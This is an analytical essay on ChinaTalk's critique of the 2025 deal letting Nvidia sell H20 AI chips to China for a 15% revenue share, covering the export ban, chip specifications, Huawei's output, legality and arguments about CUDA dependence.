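# ChinaTalk's critique of the 2025 deal to sell Nvidia H20 chips to China for a 15% revenue share

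## The H20 chip, the export ban and the 15% deal

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay just within US export limits. In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling it to China. Four months later, the government granted licences to sell the chip again and asked for 15% of the revenue. Officials, analysts and lawyers have argued since then about whether the United States got anything worthwhile in return.

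ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, published a long critique of the deal in *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode released on 13 August 2025, two days after President Trump confirmed the terms. The host, Jordan Schneider, had earlier worked at the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group. His guests were Lennart Heim, then at the policy institute RAND, and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. Heim was the firmest critic. He called the April ban "a big success" and wanted even tighter limits, but he granted that the other side had some good arguments and said he would gladly back selling the H20 if Washington got a good enough security concession for it. Miller mostly laid out both sides and pressed Heim for numbers.

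### What the chip does

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using large amounts of data, to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, reason through a problem step by step, or write text that will later help train another model.

How well a chip handles training or inference depends largely on its computing speed and its memory. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads and writes its memory, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Training depends more on computing speed, because the chip can process a lot of data at once. Inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, because a language model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece.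 AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Software also matters, because many AI developers write their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money.

The 2023 export limits were meant to slow training and were based on FLOPS. Nvidia kept the H20 under the limit and, in Heim's words, "maxed out" its memory bandwidth, which the rules did not restrict. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for inference. Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, explain that the chip became more useful after Nvidia designed it because developers turned to reasoning models after the 2023 rules came in, and these models do much of their computing while they answer. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security,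 a Washington think tank, said on the podcast that the same capacity lets Chinese labs generate training data and run experiments for their next models.

### From the 2023 limits to the 15% share

The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another guest on the Lawfare podcast, described the policy as an attempt to keep the best chips from Chinese AI companies while leaving enough on sale that those companies had less reason to turn to Chinese chipmakers. The H20, which came out in early 2024, could be sold legally under these rules. Biden's officials fought over whether to ban it and ran out of time.

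On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. It did so in an "is-informed" letter, which restricts a company without the normal rule-making process. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government's reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. A company could still apply for a licence, but the letter implied that it would be refused, so the requirement worked as a ban.

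Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter came, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue the next quarter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. He asked Trump to ease the restriction, and in mid-July news came that H20 sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets, according to Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). American carmakers and defence firms need these magnets, and China had been withholding them. Heim noted that others, including China,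 denied any link to the trade talks. Schneider thought Trump had decided on his own "because Jensen got to him".

The Commerce Department began issuing licences around 8 August. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD would give the same share for its MI308. Trump confirmed the Nvidia terms on 11 August. By his account, he asked for 20% and Huang negotiated him down to 15%. *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (Ruwitch, 2025) gives his reason for wanting a payment as "because I'm giving you a release". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the idea was Trump's own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025).

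Heim pointed out that the administration had kept the licence requirement when it could have dropped it, so each H20 sale still needed approval. He cited press reports of a weaker Nvidia chip, the B30 or B40, that the company could sell to China without a licence and that had memory bandwidth under 1.4 TB/s, compared with the H20's 4 TB/s.

The revenue share had a much weaker formal basis than the licences. An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell it out as a condition. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but that the government had published no regulation codifying it. Some Chinese customers had their licences by then, but Nvidia had not shipped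 any H20s under them, so at the end of August there was no revenue to share.

### What the money buys

Heim objected that the United States had received only money for loosening an export control. "It's just money," he said. "Money doesn't help you." Export controls exist for security reasons, he argued, so a government that loosens one should gain some security in return.

Schneider suggested that Washington might have asked China to scuttle some submarines or stop harassing the Philippines. Failing that, the 15% could buy drones for Taiwan or pay for more BIS staff to trace chips smuggled into China. It bothered him that Trump spoke of releasing Nvidia from a "restrictive covenant", a term from property deals. The diplomatic suggestions are weak, because Schneider gave no reason to think Beijing would concede so much for a chip it could buy freely until April. The spending suggestions are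 harder to dismiss, because they needed only an act of Congress, not Chinese consent. Heim added that the United States could earn money from Chinese demand without selling any chips. American cloud companies may already rent computing power to Chinese customers, and they can cut off a customer's access.

Schneider recalled Huang projecting about $15 billion a year in H20 sales, which would give the government $2.25 billion at 15%. Winter-Levy started from $15 or $16 billion but put the government's share at "something like" $600 million. That is an arithmetic error, since 15% of his sales figure is $2.25 to $2.4 billion. The sales figure is also uncertain. Shipped and blocked H20 sales in the quarter of the ban came to $7.1 billion, and a full year at that pace would yield about $4.3 billion for the Treasury, though customers may have ordered early because they feared a ban. Kress thought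 Nvidia might ship less than that in the autumn quarter, $2 to $5 billion if the political obstacles cleared, which would give the government $300 to $750 million.

Heim's objection holds at any of these figures, because he was not arguing for a higher percentage. Peter Harrell, who handled international economics in the Biden White House, made the same point in WUGA's *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). If the chips pose a risk, he said, you can sell older ones or restrict who uses them, but taking 15% of the revenue does not reduce the risk. Egan worried about allies, because Washington had pressed the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China in the name of shared security and was now taking a cut of US chip sales there.

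The administration denied that the sales put security at risk. "There are no national security concerns here," Bessent said in an interview reported by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be 'Beta Test' for Future Export Deals* (2025). He placed the H20 "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". If he was right, Washington had no need to seek a security concession in return for allowing the sales. Nvidia would become the "bellwether" for Chinese technology, Chinese developers would come to depend on American products, as Lutnick hoped, and taxpayers would collect a share of the revenue from a harmless trade. Bessent said the money would go towards the national debt, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a ‘model’*. Harrell, who criticised the deal, also thought Trump had already accepted that the H20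 was safe to sell, and then saw a chance to raise money for the government.

This position is coherent, and it answers Heim if the H20 is harmless. But the same administration had restricted the chip in April over the supercomputer risk, and the chip had not changed since. The administration had also kept the licence requirement. Licences let Washington cap the volume or cut off sales later, which is a fair reason to require them but doesn't justify the 15% share.

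Harrell was more worried about future licence applications. The government has traditionally issued export licences free or for a small processing fee, and officials only had to consider whether a sale would hurt national security. Now they also know that approving a sale brings in money. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, objected to the precedent on the same grounds. But Bessent said of the arrangement, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?"

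### Whether the government may charge it

The deal faces two legal obstacles. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export licence application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on articles "exported from any State". The White House had not resolved these legal questions when it announced the deal. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

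The constitutional argument is the weaker of the two. Harrell expected government lawyers to reply that the H20 is made in Taiwan, so perhaps no American state exports it, and that what leaves the United States is the chip's design, which may not count as an "article". He thought a challenger should probably win anyway. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, concedes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the clause reaches goods shipped from abroad. She relies more on the statutory ban on fees, and on the argument that a charge that raises revenue and is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence is a tax, which only Congress can impose.

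The statute's fee ban looks like a much bigger obstacle. The government could argue that the payment is unconnected to the licences because they never mention the 15%. That would be hard to sustain, since Trump himself described the payment as the price of the release. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a study of the later deal for the faster H200 chip, points out that no court has ruled on what the ban covers.

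The charge is probably unlawful, but it can last a long time because a court can only rule if somebody sues, and Nvidia has little reason to. As Harrell put it, Huang was choosing between 85% of the China revenue and none of it. Harrell doubted that anyone else could show the direct harm that a federal court requires, unless the government made them pay too. Dong thinks others could, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, AI companies that compete with the buyers, and even states that tax Nvidia's income. By March 2026, the only lawsuit the Congressional Research Service described came from two Nvidia shareholders, who sought company records and did not ask the court to strike anything down.

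### Who pays the 15%

Harrell also argued that if the administration is allowing H20 sales to keep Chinese companies on American chips, the levy works against that goal by making those chips more expensive relative to Huawei's. TBPN Digest's *the Nvidia 15% revshare is unprecedented, legally dubious* (2025) summarises his argument this way. To keep as much money per chip as before, Nvidia would have to raise its price by nearly 18% (1 divided by 0.85 is about 1.18).

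Nvidia might not raise the H20's price to cover the 15% charge. Harrell himself said on the Lawfare podcast that the H20 is old and cheap enough to make that Nvidia could absorb the charge and still earn a very high margin, and Egan had read that the company was already discounting its chips in China. But Nvidia warned in its August filing, quoted in Gordon (2025), *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, that a revenue share could raise its costs and "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements". Huawei is the obvious competitor, and how much it could gain from a more expensive H20 depends on how many chips it has to sell.

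## Chip specifications and production counts: how much inference capacity the sales would add

Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that Huawei had "a chip that does the same thing". If both claims were true, the sales would give China very little. The first is half right and the second is closer to the truth than his critics admitted, but Trump left out how few of those chips Huawei could make.

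### Is the H20 obsolete?

The table compares the H20 with the H100, a much faster Nvidia chip that US rules keep out of China, and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025. It gives computing speed in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI. The H20's speed comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100's speed and the 910C's memory size come from the research group Epoch AI. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the 910C's rated speed at 80% of the H100's. Heim gave the 910C's memory bandwidth on ChinaTalk. The other memory figures come from Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest post that ChinaTalk published in March 2025. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

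| | H20 | H100 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (teraFLOPS) | 148 | 989 | about 790 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Memory size (GB) | 96 | 80 | 128 |
| Most tokens per second for one user, at 70 GB per token | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| Operations the chip can do per byte it reads | 37 | 291 | about 247 |

For each new token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model generates, the chip has to read the model's weights (its internal numbers) and a stored record of the text so far. Much of the processor is idle during these reads. Somala says chips typically use about 10% of their computing speed when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training.

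Suppose a chip has to read 70 GB for each token. The H20 reads 4,000 GB a second, so it can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second for one user. The limit is 49 for the H100, which Washington considers too powerful to sell to China, and 46 for the 910C. Speculative decoding can exceed these limits on all three chips by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this can halve the time per token.

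The H20 looks much worse when it serves many users at once, as companies usually do. The chip can read the weights once and use them for every user in the batch. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per user, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of users, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. The H20 can do only 37 operations for each byte it reads, so its processor becomes the bottleneck beyond about 37 users, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the threshold at 214 for a variant of the H100 with a slower processor. If the 70 GB is all weights, the H20 levels off at about 2,100 tokens a second across all its users and the H100 at about 14,000.

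The Institute for Progress says without qualification that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That matches the difference in memory bandwidth, but it should hold only for small batches. The H20 is also slow at reading long prompts. A chip can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, so computing speed is the limit.

In a large batch, each user's stored record takes up memory and the chip must read each record separately, so batching doesn't reduce the memory needed or the reading. Somala therefore expected memory to remain the limit for long texts, which would suit the H20, and reasoning models and agents produce a lot of long text.

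Whether he was right depends on the model. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, gives figures implying that DeepSeek-V3 does about 510 operations for each byte it reads from the stored record, while Alibaba's large Qwen3 model does about 32. At the 8-bit precision StepFun used, the H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. DeepSeek shrank the stored record so much that computing speed limits the H20 when it runs DeepSeek-V3, and the model's ratio of operations to bytes is the same at 8,000 tokens of text as at 32,000. StepFun calculated that the H20 was the cheapest chip for running Qwen3, but that DeepSeek-V3 ran most cheaply on the H800, a modified H100 that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023.

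The H20 is good at inference for some models and mediocre for others. Heim was right to reject the word "obsolete", but he went too far in calling the chip "amazing" at running reasoning models.

### Does Huawei have its equal?

On paper, the 910C has more than five times the H20's computing speed, a third more memory and 80% of its memory bandwidth. Trump's comparison is fair on those numbers. In practice, the 910C performs below its ratings, and Somala and McGuire both say DeepSeek got only about 60% of the H100's inference performance from it.

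The processor itself seems to work well. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports 77–83% of peak speed on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model. Software is more likely to be the problem. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes running a recent DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend chips, with software support least mature for the newest parts of the model's design. Still, a chip with 60% of the H100's performance should outperform the H20 on a busy server.

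Huawei's bigger difficulty is making enough 910C chips. The 910C needs high-bandwidth memory, and the United States banned direct sales of that memory to China in December 2024. US regulations have a test for claims like Trump's. A foreign product makes an export control pointless only if it is comparable in quality and available "in sufficient quantities". The Institute for Progress argued that the 910C clearly failed the quantity requirement.

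### Why inference capacity matters

A month before the April ban, Somala made the fullest case for counting inference chips. He argued that running models was becoming as important to AI progress as training them. As Egan later did, he pointed to reasoning models and the training data they can generate, and he expected each stronger model to generate better data for the next. Agents keep a model running throughout long tasks that use tools such as web browsers and code editors. If AI systems start to do AI research, a country with more inference capacity can run more of them in parallel, and Somala thought even a small lead could compound.

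He added that a chip one generation old might still deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance, so H20s sold in 2025 would stay useful for years.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis agreed that H20s would help with training. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out that in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. They expected H20s to speed up DeepSeek's progress noticeably.

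Somala's post is weak where it treats an efficiency gap between two models as a lasting gap between two countries. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's comparable o1, and that a thirtyfold efficiency advantage would let China run nearly twice as much inference as America even if export controls left it with one-fifteenth of the hardware. But DeepSeek published its main methods, so American labs can use them too. Once they do, China would be back to one-fifteenth of America's inference capacity. Somala saw part of this problem. He described DeepSeek's gains as a continuation of a general fall in inference costs, and warned that Chinese labs might keep future methods secret.

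By 2026 he was writing about Huawei for Epoch AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report in which Epoch AI accepts that methods needing less memory bandwidth would help Nvidia as well as Huawei.

His case for restricting the H20 doesn't depend on the multiplier. If better methods get more out of every chip, each H20 is worth more to its buyer, no matter who invented the methods.

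### A million H20s against Huawei's output

Heim thought the quantity of chips mattered far more than their quality. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," he said. He compared projections that Nvidia would sell a million H20s with an estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascends in 2025.

ChinaTalk's transcript attributes the 200,000 figure to Lutnick and adds that "Tesla also testified", which is almost certainly a mistake for Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. Kessler gave the figure at a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) shows that he meant it as an upper limit on how many advanced AI chips Huawei could make that year. He also warned Congress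 against complacency, because China was investing heavily to make more.

Heim's five-to-one ratio is based on the number of chips. If all 200,000 Ascends were 910Cs, a million H20s would have about six times their total memory bandwidth but slightly less total computing speed. On that assumption, the sales would raise China's supply of bandwidth for the year to about seven times what the Ascends alone provide, but only roughly double its supply of computing speed.

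The 200,000 figure was probably much too low. Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls, and Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly before the ban on its sale took effect. Epoch AI's later estimates are 800,000 Ascends for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The next table shows how the comparison changes with each figure. It counts the older 910B as half a 910C because Huawei builds the 910C from two 910B processors.

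| | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) | Total computing speed (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 4.0 | 150,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips | 0.6 | 160,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips | 2.3 | about 580,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips | 3.9 | 880,000 |

At the higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, a million H20s would have less than twice the bandwidth of that output and about a quarter of its computing speed. This weakens Heim's argument but doesn't refute it, because a million H20s would still match the bandwidth of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

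Much of Huawei's output also depended on foreign parts that it could not easily replace. Patel and colleagues forecast that China's own memory production would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Huawei got around the shortage partly by using up its stockpile and partly by fitting half its 2026 chips with slower memory. Epoch AI says Huawei designed those chips for reading prompts, the part of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth. They are a poor substitute for H20s in generating answers.

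Demand for H20s was at least as large as Heim assumed. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress put the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at more than $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. China already had roughly a million, so the orders would have more than doubled its stock. The institute also called the orders six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster. Colossus used H100s, and the 1.3 million H20s would have had about the same total computing speed as that cluster and nearly eight times its bandwidth.

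### Huawei against Nvidia

In autumn 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. ChinaTalk replied in October with *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an episode with Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council. McGuire used the two companies' published plans to multiply the quality of each side's chips by the quantity. Nvidia's best chip was then about four times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected it to be 26 times as powerful by late 2027. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match it. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's manufacturing, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, compared with TSMC's entire output of 17 million.

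By December, McGuire had lowered his estimate of Nvidia's per-chip performance lead over Huawei in 2027 to 17 times. He had also raised his forecast of Nvidia's production to about 10 million chips, so by the same calculation Huawei would still need to make more than 170 million chips to match Nvidia's total computing power.

These totals measure computing speed, which the H20 is weak in. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth would be four to eight times. By that measure, Huawei would need roughly 30 to 60 million chips, still far more than it could make.

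McGuire's December paper includes a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which he describes as double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire says the firm estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, apparently confusing its 2025 estimate with its 2026 forecast. His "aggressive" scenario was close to the figure Epoch AI now considers most likely. The error hardly affects his conclusion, because even with 800,000 chips Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

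White House officials put more weight on whole systems than on single chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted a press report that the officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, so Huawei needs more than five chips for each of Nvidia's. Huawei could have built about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems from all the 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025.

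McGuire's comparison is good evidence that Huawei won't catch Nvidia soon. It is less useful for judging the H20 deal, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei mainly supplies China. The deal should be judged by how much the H20s would add to the chips Chinese companies could otherwise get.

### Could China train frontier models on H20s?

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gave the best defence of the sales on security grounds. He argues that a country that can buy only H20s doesn't have the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. US policy had aimed to slow China's most advanced AI development without holding back its economy, and Beijing had adjusted to that. If Washington banned inference chips, Beijing would take it as a sign that the United States now also meant to limit how widely Chinese businesses could use AI. China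 might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI project or tighter controls on rare earths. Leicht questions why the United States would take that risk if it is already winning.

His technical premise is too strong. H20s can train a model, though it is expensive because it takes nearly seven of them to match one H100. The Institute for Progress found signs that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, though the instructions Tencent published cover only the later fine-tuning. Based on the institute's estimate of the computing required, 20,000 H20s running at 40% of their rated speed could train the model in about five weeks. A newer frontier model would require far more computing.

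Buyers would also have little reason to use H20s this way, because they could run existing models on them and move their faster chips to training. Patel and colleagues imagine Chinese labs doing the main training on H800s, reinforcement learning on H20s, and serving the public on H20s and Ascends. A million H20s could replace nearly 1.2 million H100s where bandwidth is the limit, but only about 150,000 where computing speed is. Leicht replies to this objection that a policy of limiting China's total computing power would look to Beijing like an attack on its economy. That may be true, but it concerns how China would react and doesn't answer the technical objection.

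Leicht was not sure that the United States should sell the chips. He worried most that every H20 sold to China could free a Huawei chip to be exported and compete with American chips abroad.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have the computing speed of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's weaker software probably makes the gap wider in practice than these figures suggest.

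In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a lower Institute for Progress estimate of 1–2% of US production. The two figures have different denominators because the United States has chip designers besides Nvidia.

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on chip counts. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. One site can't establish a national total, but the result is consistent with China having plenty of electricity and too few good chips.

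Counts of Chinese-made chips leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Citing the South China Morning Post, the Russian trade site ServerNews puts this rented power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's whole output for the year (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). A Chinese company that can rent H100s in Malaysia has less need for H20s at home, although Patel and colleagues note that Beijing won't let large amounts of Chinese data leave the country. The counts also treat Huawei's output as fixed, but Nvidia and the administration argued that selling H20s would reduce it.

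## Arguments and precedents on dependence: would sales keep China on American technology?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the bluntest case for selling the H20. He told CNBC on 15 July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick: Seeking to Get China Developers ‘Addicted’ to US Stack* (2025). A technology stack is the set of layers under an AI product, including chips, software, cloud services and models. According to Newsio, Lutnick thought the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own" chips, so American companies had to stay one step ahead.

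Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already argued on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that China would have AI with or without American chips, and that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He said half of the world's AI researchers were in China. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said that as more Nvidia chips come into use, more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and increases sales. A ban, in his view, pushes Chinese developers to build up a rival platform.

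He extended the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Chinese labs release many of the best open models, which anyone can download. If the labs tune those models for Huawei's chips, buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa may find that they run best on Huawei's chips. Nvidia would then lose customers outside China.

White House officials talked more about Huawei. Wccftech reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, did not want to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market", which it could use to grow and compete worldwide. In October he defended the policy in a television interview covered in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). According to the transcript on Dailymotion, he said that selling China nothing would speed up its drive for independence, and that the United States would have won if its technology had, say, 80% of the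 world market in five years. Wccftech's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared a Huawei "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He took Beijing's warnings against the H20 as a sign that it feared Nvidia becoming the standard in China, Export Compliance Daily reported.

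These statements combine three claims: Chinese developers will stay on CUDA, Huawei will lose revenue and users, and Washington will gain leverage it can use later. One can be true without the others. For example, developers might stay on CUDA for years without Huawei losing any sales.

### Would developers stay on CUDA?

Lennart Heim accepted on ChinaTalk that moving from CUDA to Huawei's software is painful, but he treated it as "a one-time transition cost". He said Google had moved to its own chips and OpenAI was using Amazon's Trainium chips. He probably meant Anthropic, not OpenAI, since later in the episode he described Anthropic as moving to Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang has since said Trainium's growth is "100% Anthropic", a remark quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

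Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, went much further on ChinaTalk in December 2025, just after Trump approved sales of the faster H200. "There is no addiction — chips aren't cocaine," he said. He argued that companies had moved off CUDA in months, that AI could rewrite the code, and that Chinese firms would switch to Huawei "in days or weeks" once its chips were good enough.

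Chinese AI developers would struggle to leave Nvidia's platform quickly. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, at the government's insistence, and failed because of persistent technical problems, according to a Financial Times report cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Google has been designing its own AI chips for about a decade, so its example shows that a company can do without CUDA but not that it can leave quickly. Huang's account of losing Anthropic also suggests that switching platforms is hard. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early, and by the time Nvidia was ready to invest, Anthropic had done a lot of work to fit its models to their chips.

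Huang himself compared Nvidia's chips with x86 and ARM, the processor designs behind most PCs and phones. "We are not a car," he told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that a driver can easily change brands but software ties people to a processor. The comparison is weaker for large AI labs. A PC owner depends on programs from many companies, each of which would have to convert its own. A large lab runs a few models that its own engineers maintain, so it can do the conversion itself. As Patel pointed out, Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Small developers without such engineers are more likely to stay on CUDA, but the big H20 orders came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

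Huang has a decent reply to Heim's point that switching is a one-time cost. Once Chinese companies have paid to leave CUDA, they have little reason to pay again to come back, so delaying their exit for several years would be worth something to Nvidia. Whether H20 sales would delay it depends on what the buyers expect Washington to do next. If a company sees a 30% chance of another ban that would cost it $1 billion, it should be willing to spend up to $300 million now to be able to run its models on Ascends.

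Jordan Schneider thought the April ban had taught Chinese companies, without any help from Beijing, that "this door could be closed at any time." Heim agreed, and said the big cloud companies were already buying Ascends as a hedge. Chris Miller wondered whether they might leave the Ascends "in the closet" and do their real work on Nvidia chips. Schneider agreed that managers would prefer whichever chips earned more money, up to a point. Miller also said good data on these decisions was hard to get, so the extent of the hedging was unclear.

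By December Schneider was surer, saying that chip sales had become a "political football" and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were unlikely to bet their futures on Nvidia. Alperovitch added that no company wants to depend on one expensive supplier, and that Nvidia's chips were so scarce that Chinese buyers would need other suppliers anyway. That argument is better than his claim that switching is trivial. It holds even if switching is slow and costly, since buyers would then have reason to start early.

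Schneider also objected to calling a chip sale a sale of the American stack, since the whole stack would be Nvidia chips in a data centre run by Amazon or Google, with Western models on top. Alperovitch compared the plan to selling China Ford cars in the hope that it would never want another make. Schneider thought even that was generous and said, "It's selling the axles." This was a little unfair to Huang, because CUDA, the layer he cares about, comes with the chips. But everything above CUDA can be Chinese. Huang would count it as a success if DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen ran best on Nvidia hardware, yet those models compete with American ones. When Patel asked him what good it would do if a Chinese lab used Nvidia chips to be first to find the security holes in American software, Huang conceded that it was "not good" and said, "let's not let it happen."

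### Would Huawei lose revenue and users?

Huawei loses revenue only if a customer buys an H20 instead of an Ascend. While Huawei can't make enough chips, many H20s will go to customers it could not have supplied. Heim said that if he were running the Chinese government, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could produce and "fill the rest with some nice Nvidia chips". This would have been easy, because H20 orders in early 2025 exceeded even the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

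Huang had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% under the restrictions. Schneider complained that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind this claim. A falling share also doesn't mean that Huawei replaced the missing chips. Schneider suspected that the whole market had shrunk.

Heim expected Beijing to fund a domestic chip industry whatever Washington sold, because Beijing saw one as "an existential priority". He added that AI chips are a small part of chipmaking. Manufacturers usually try out each new process on phone processors, so making chips for Huawei's phones would keep improving the technology used in its Ascend AI chips. This does help the Ascend's processor, but it does little for high-bandwidth memory or AI software, two of the Ascend's main weaknesses.

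On software, Heim conceded part of the argument, saying, "The less people use Huawei's AI software ecosystem, the worse it is." Engineers who work on H20s aren't finding Huawei's bugs or writing tools for its chips. This is the strongest part of the case for selling, and it holds even if Huawei loses no revenue. But the effect will be small if companies use both Nvidia and Huawei chips because they can't get enough of either.

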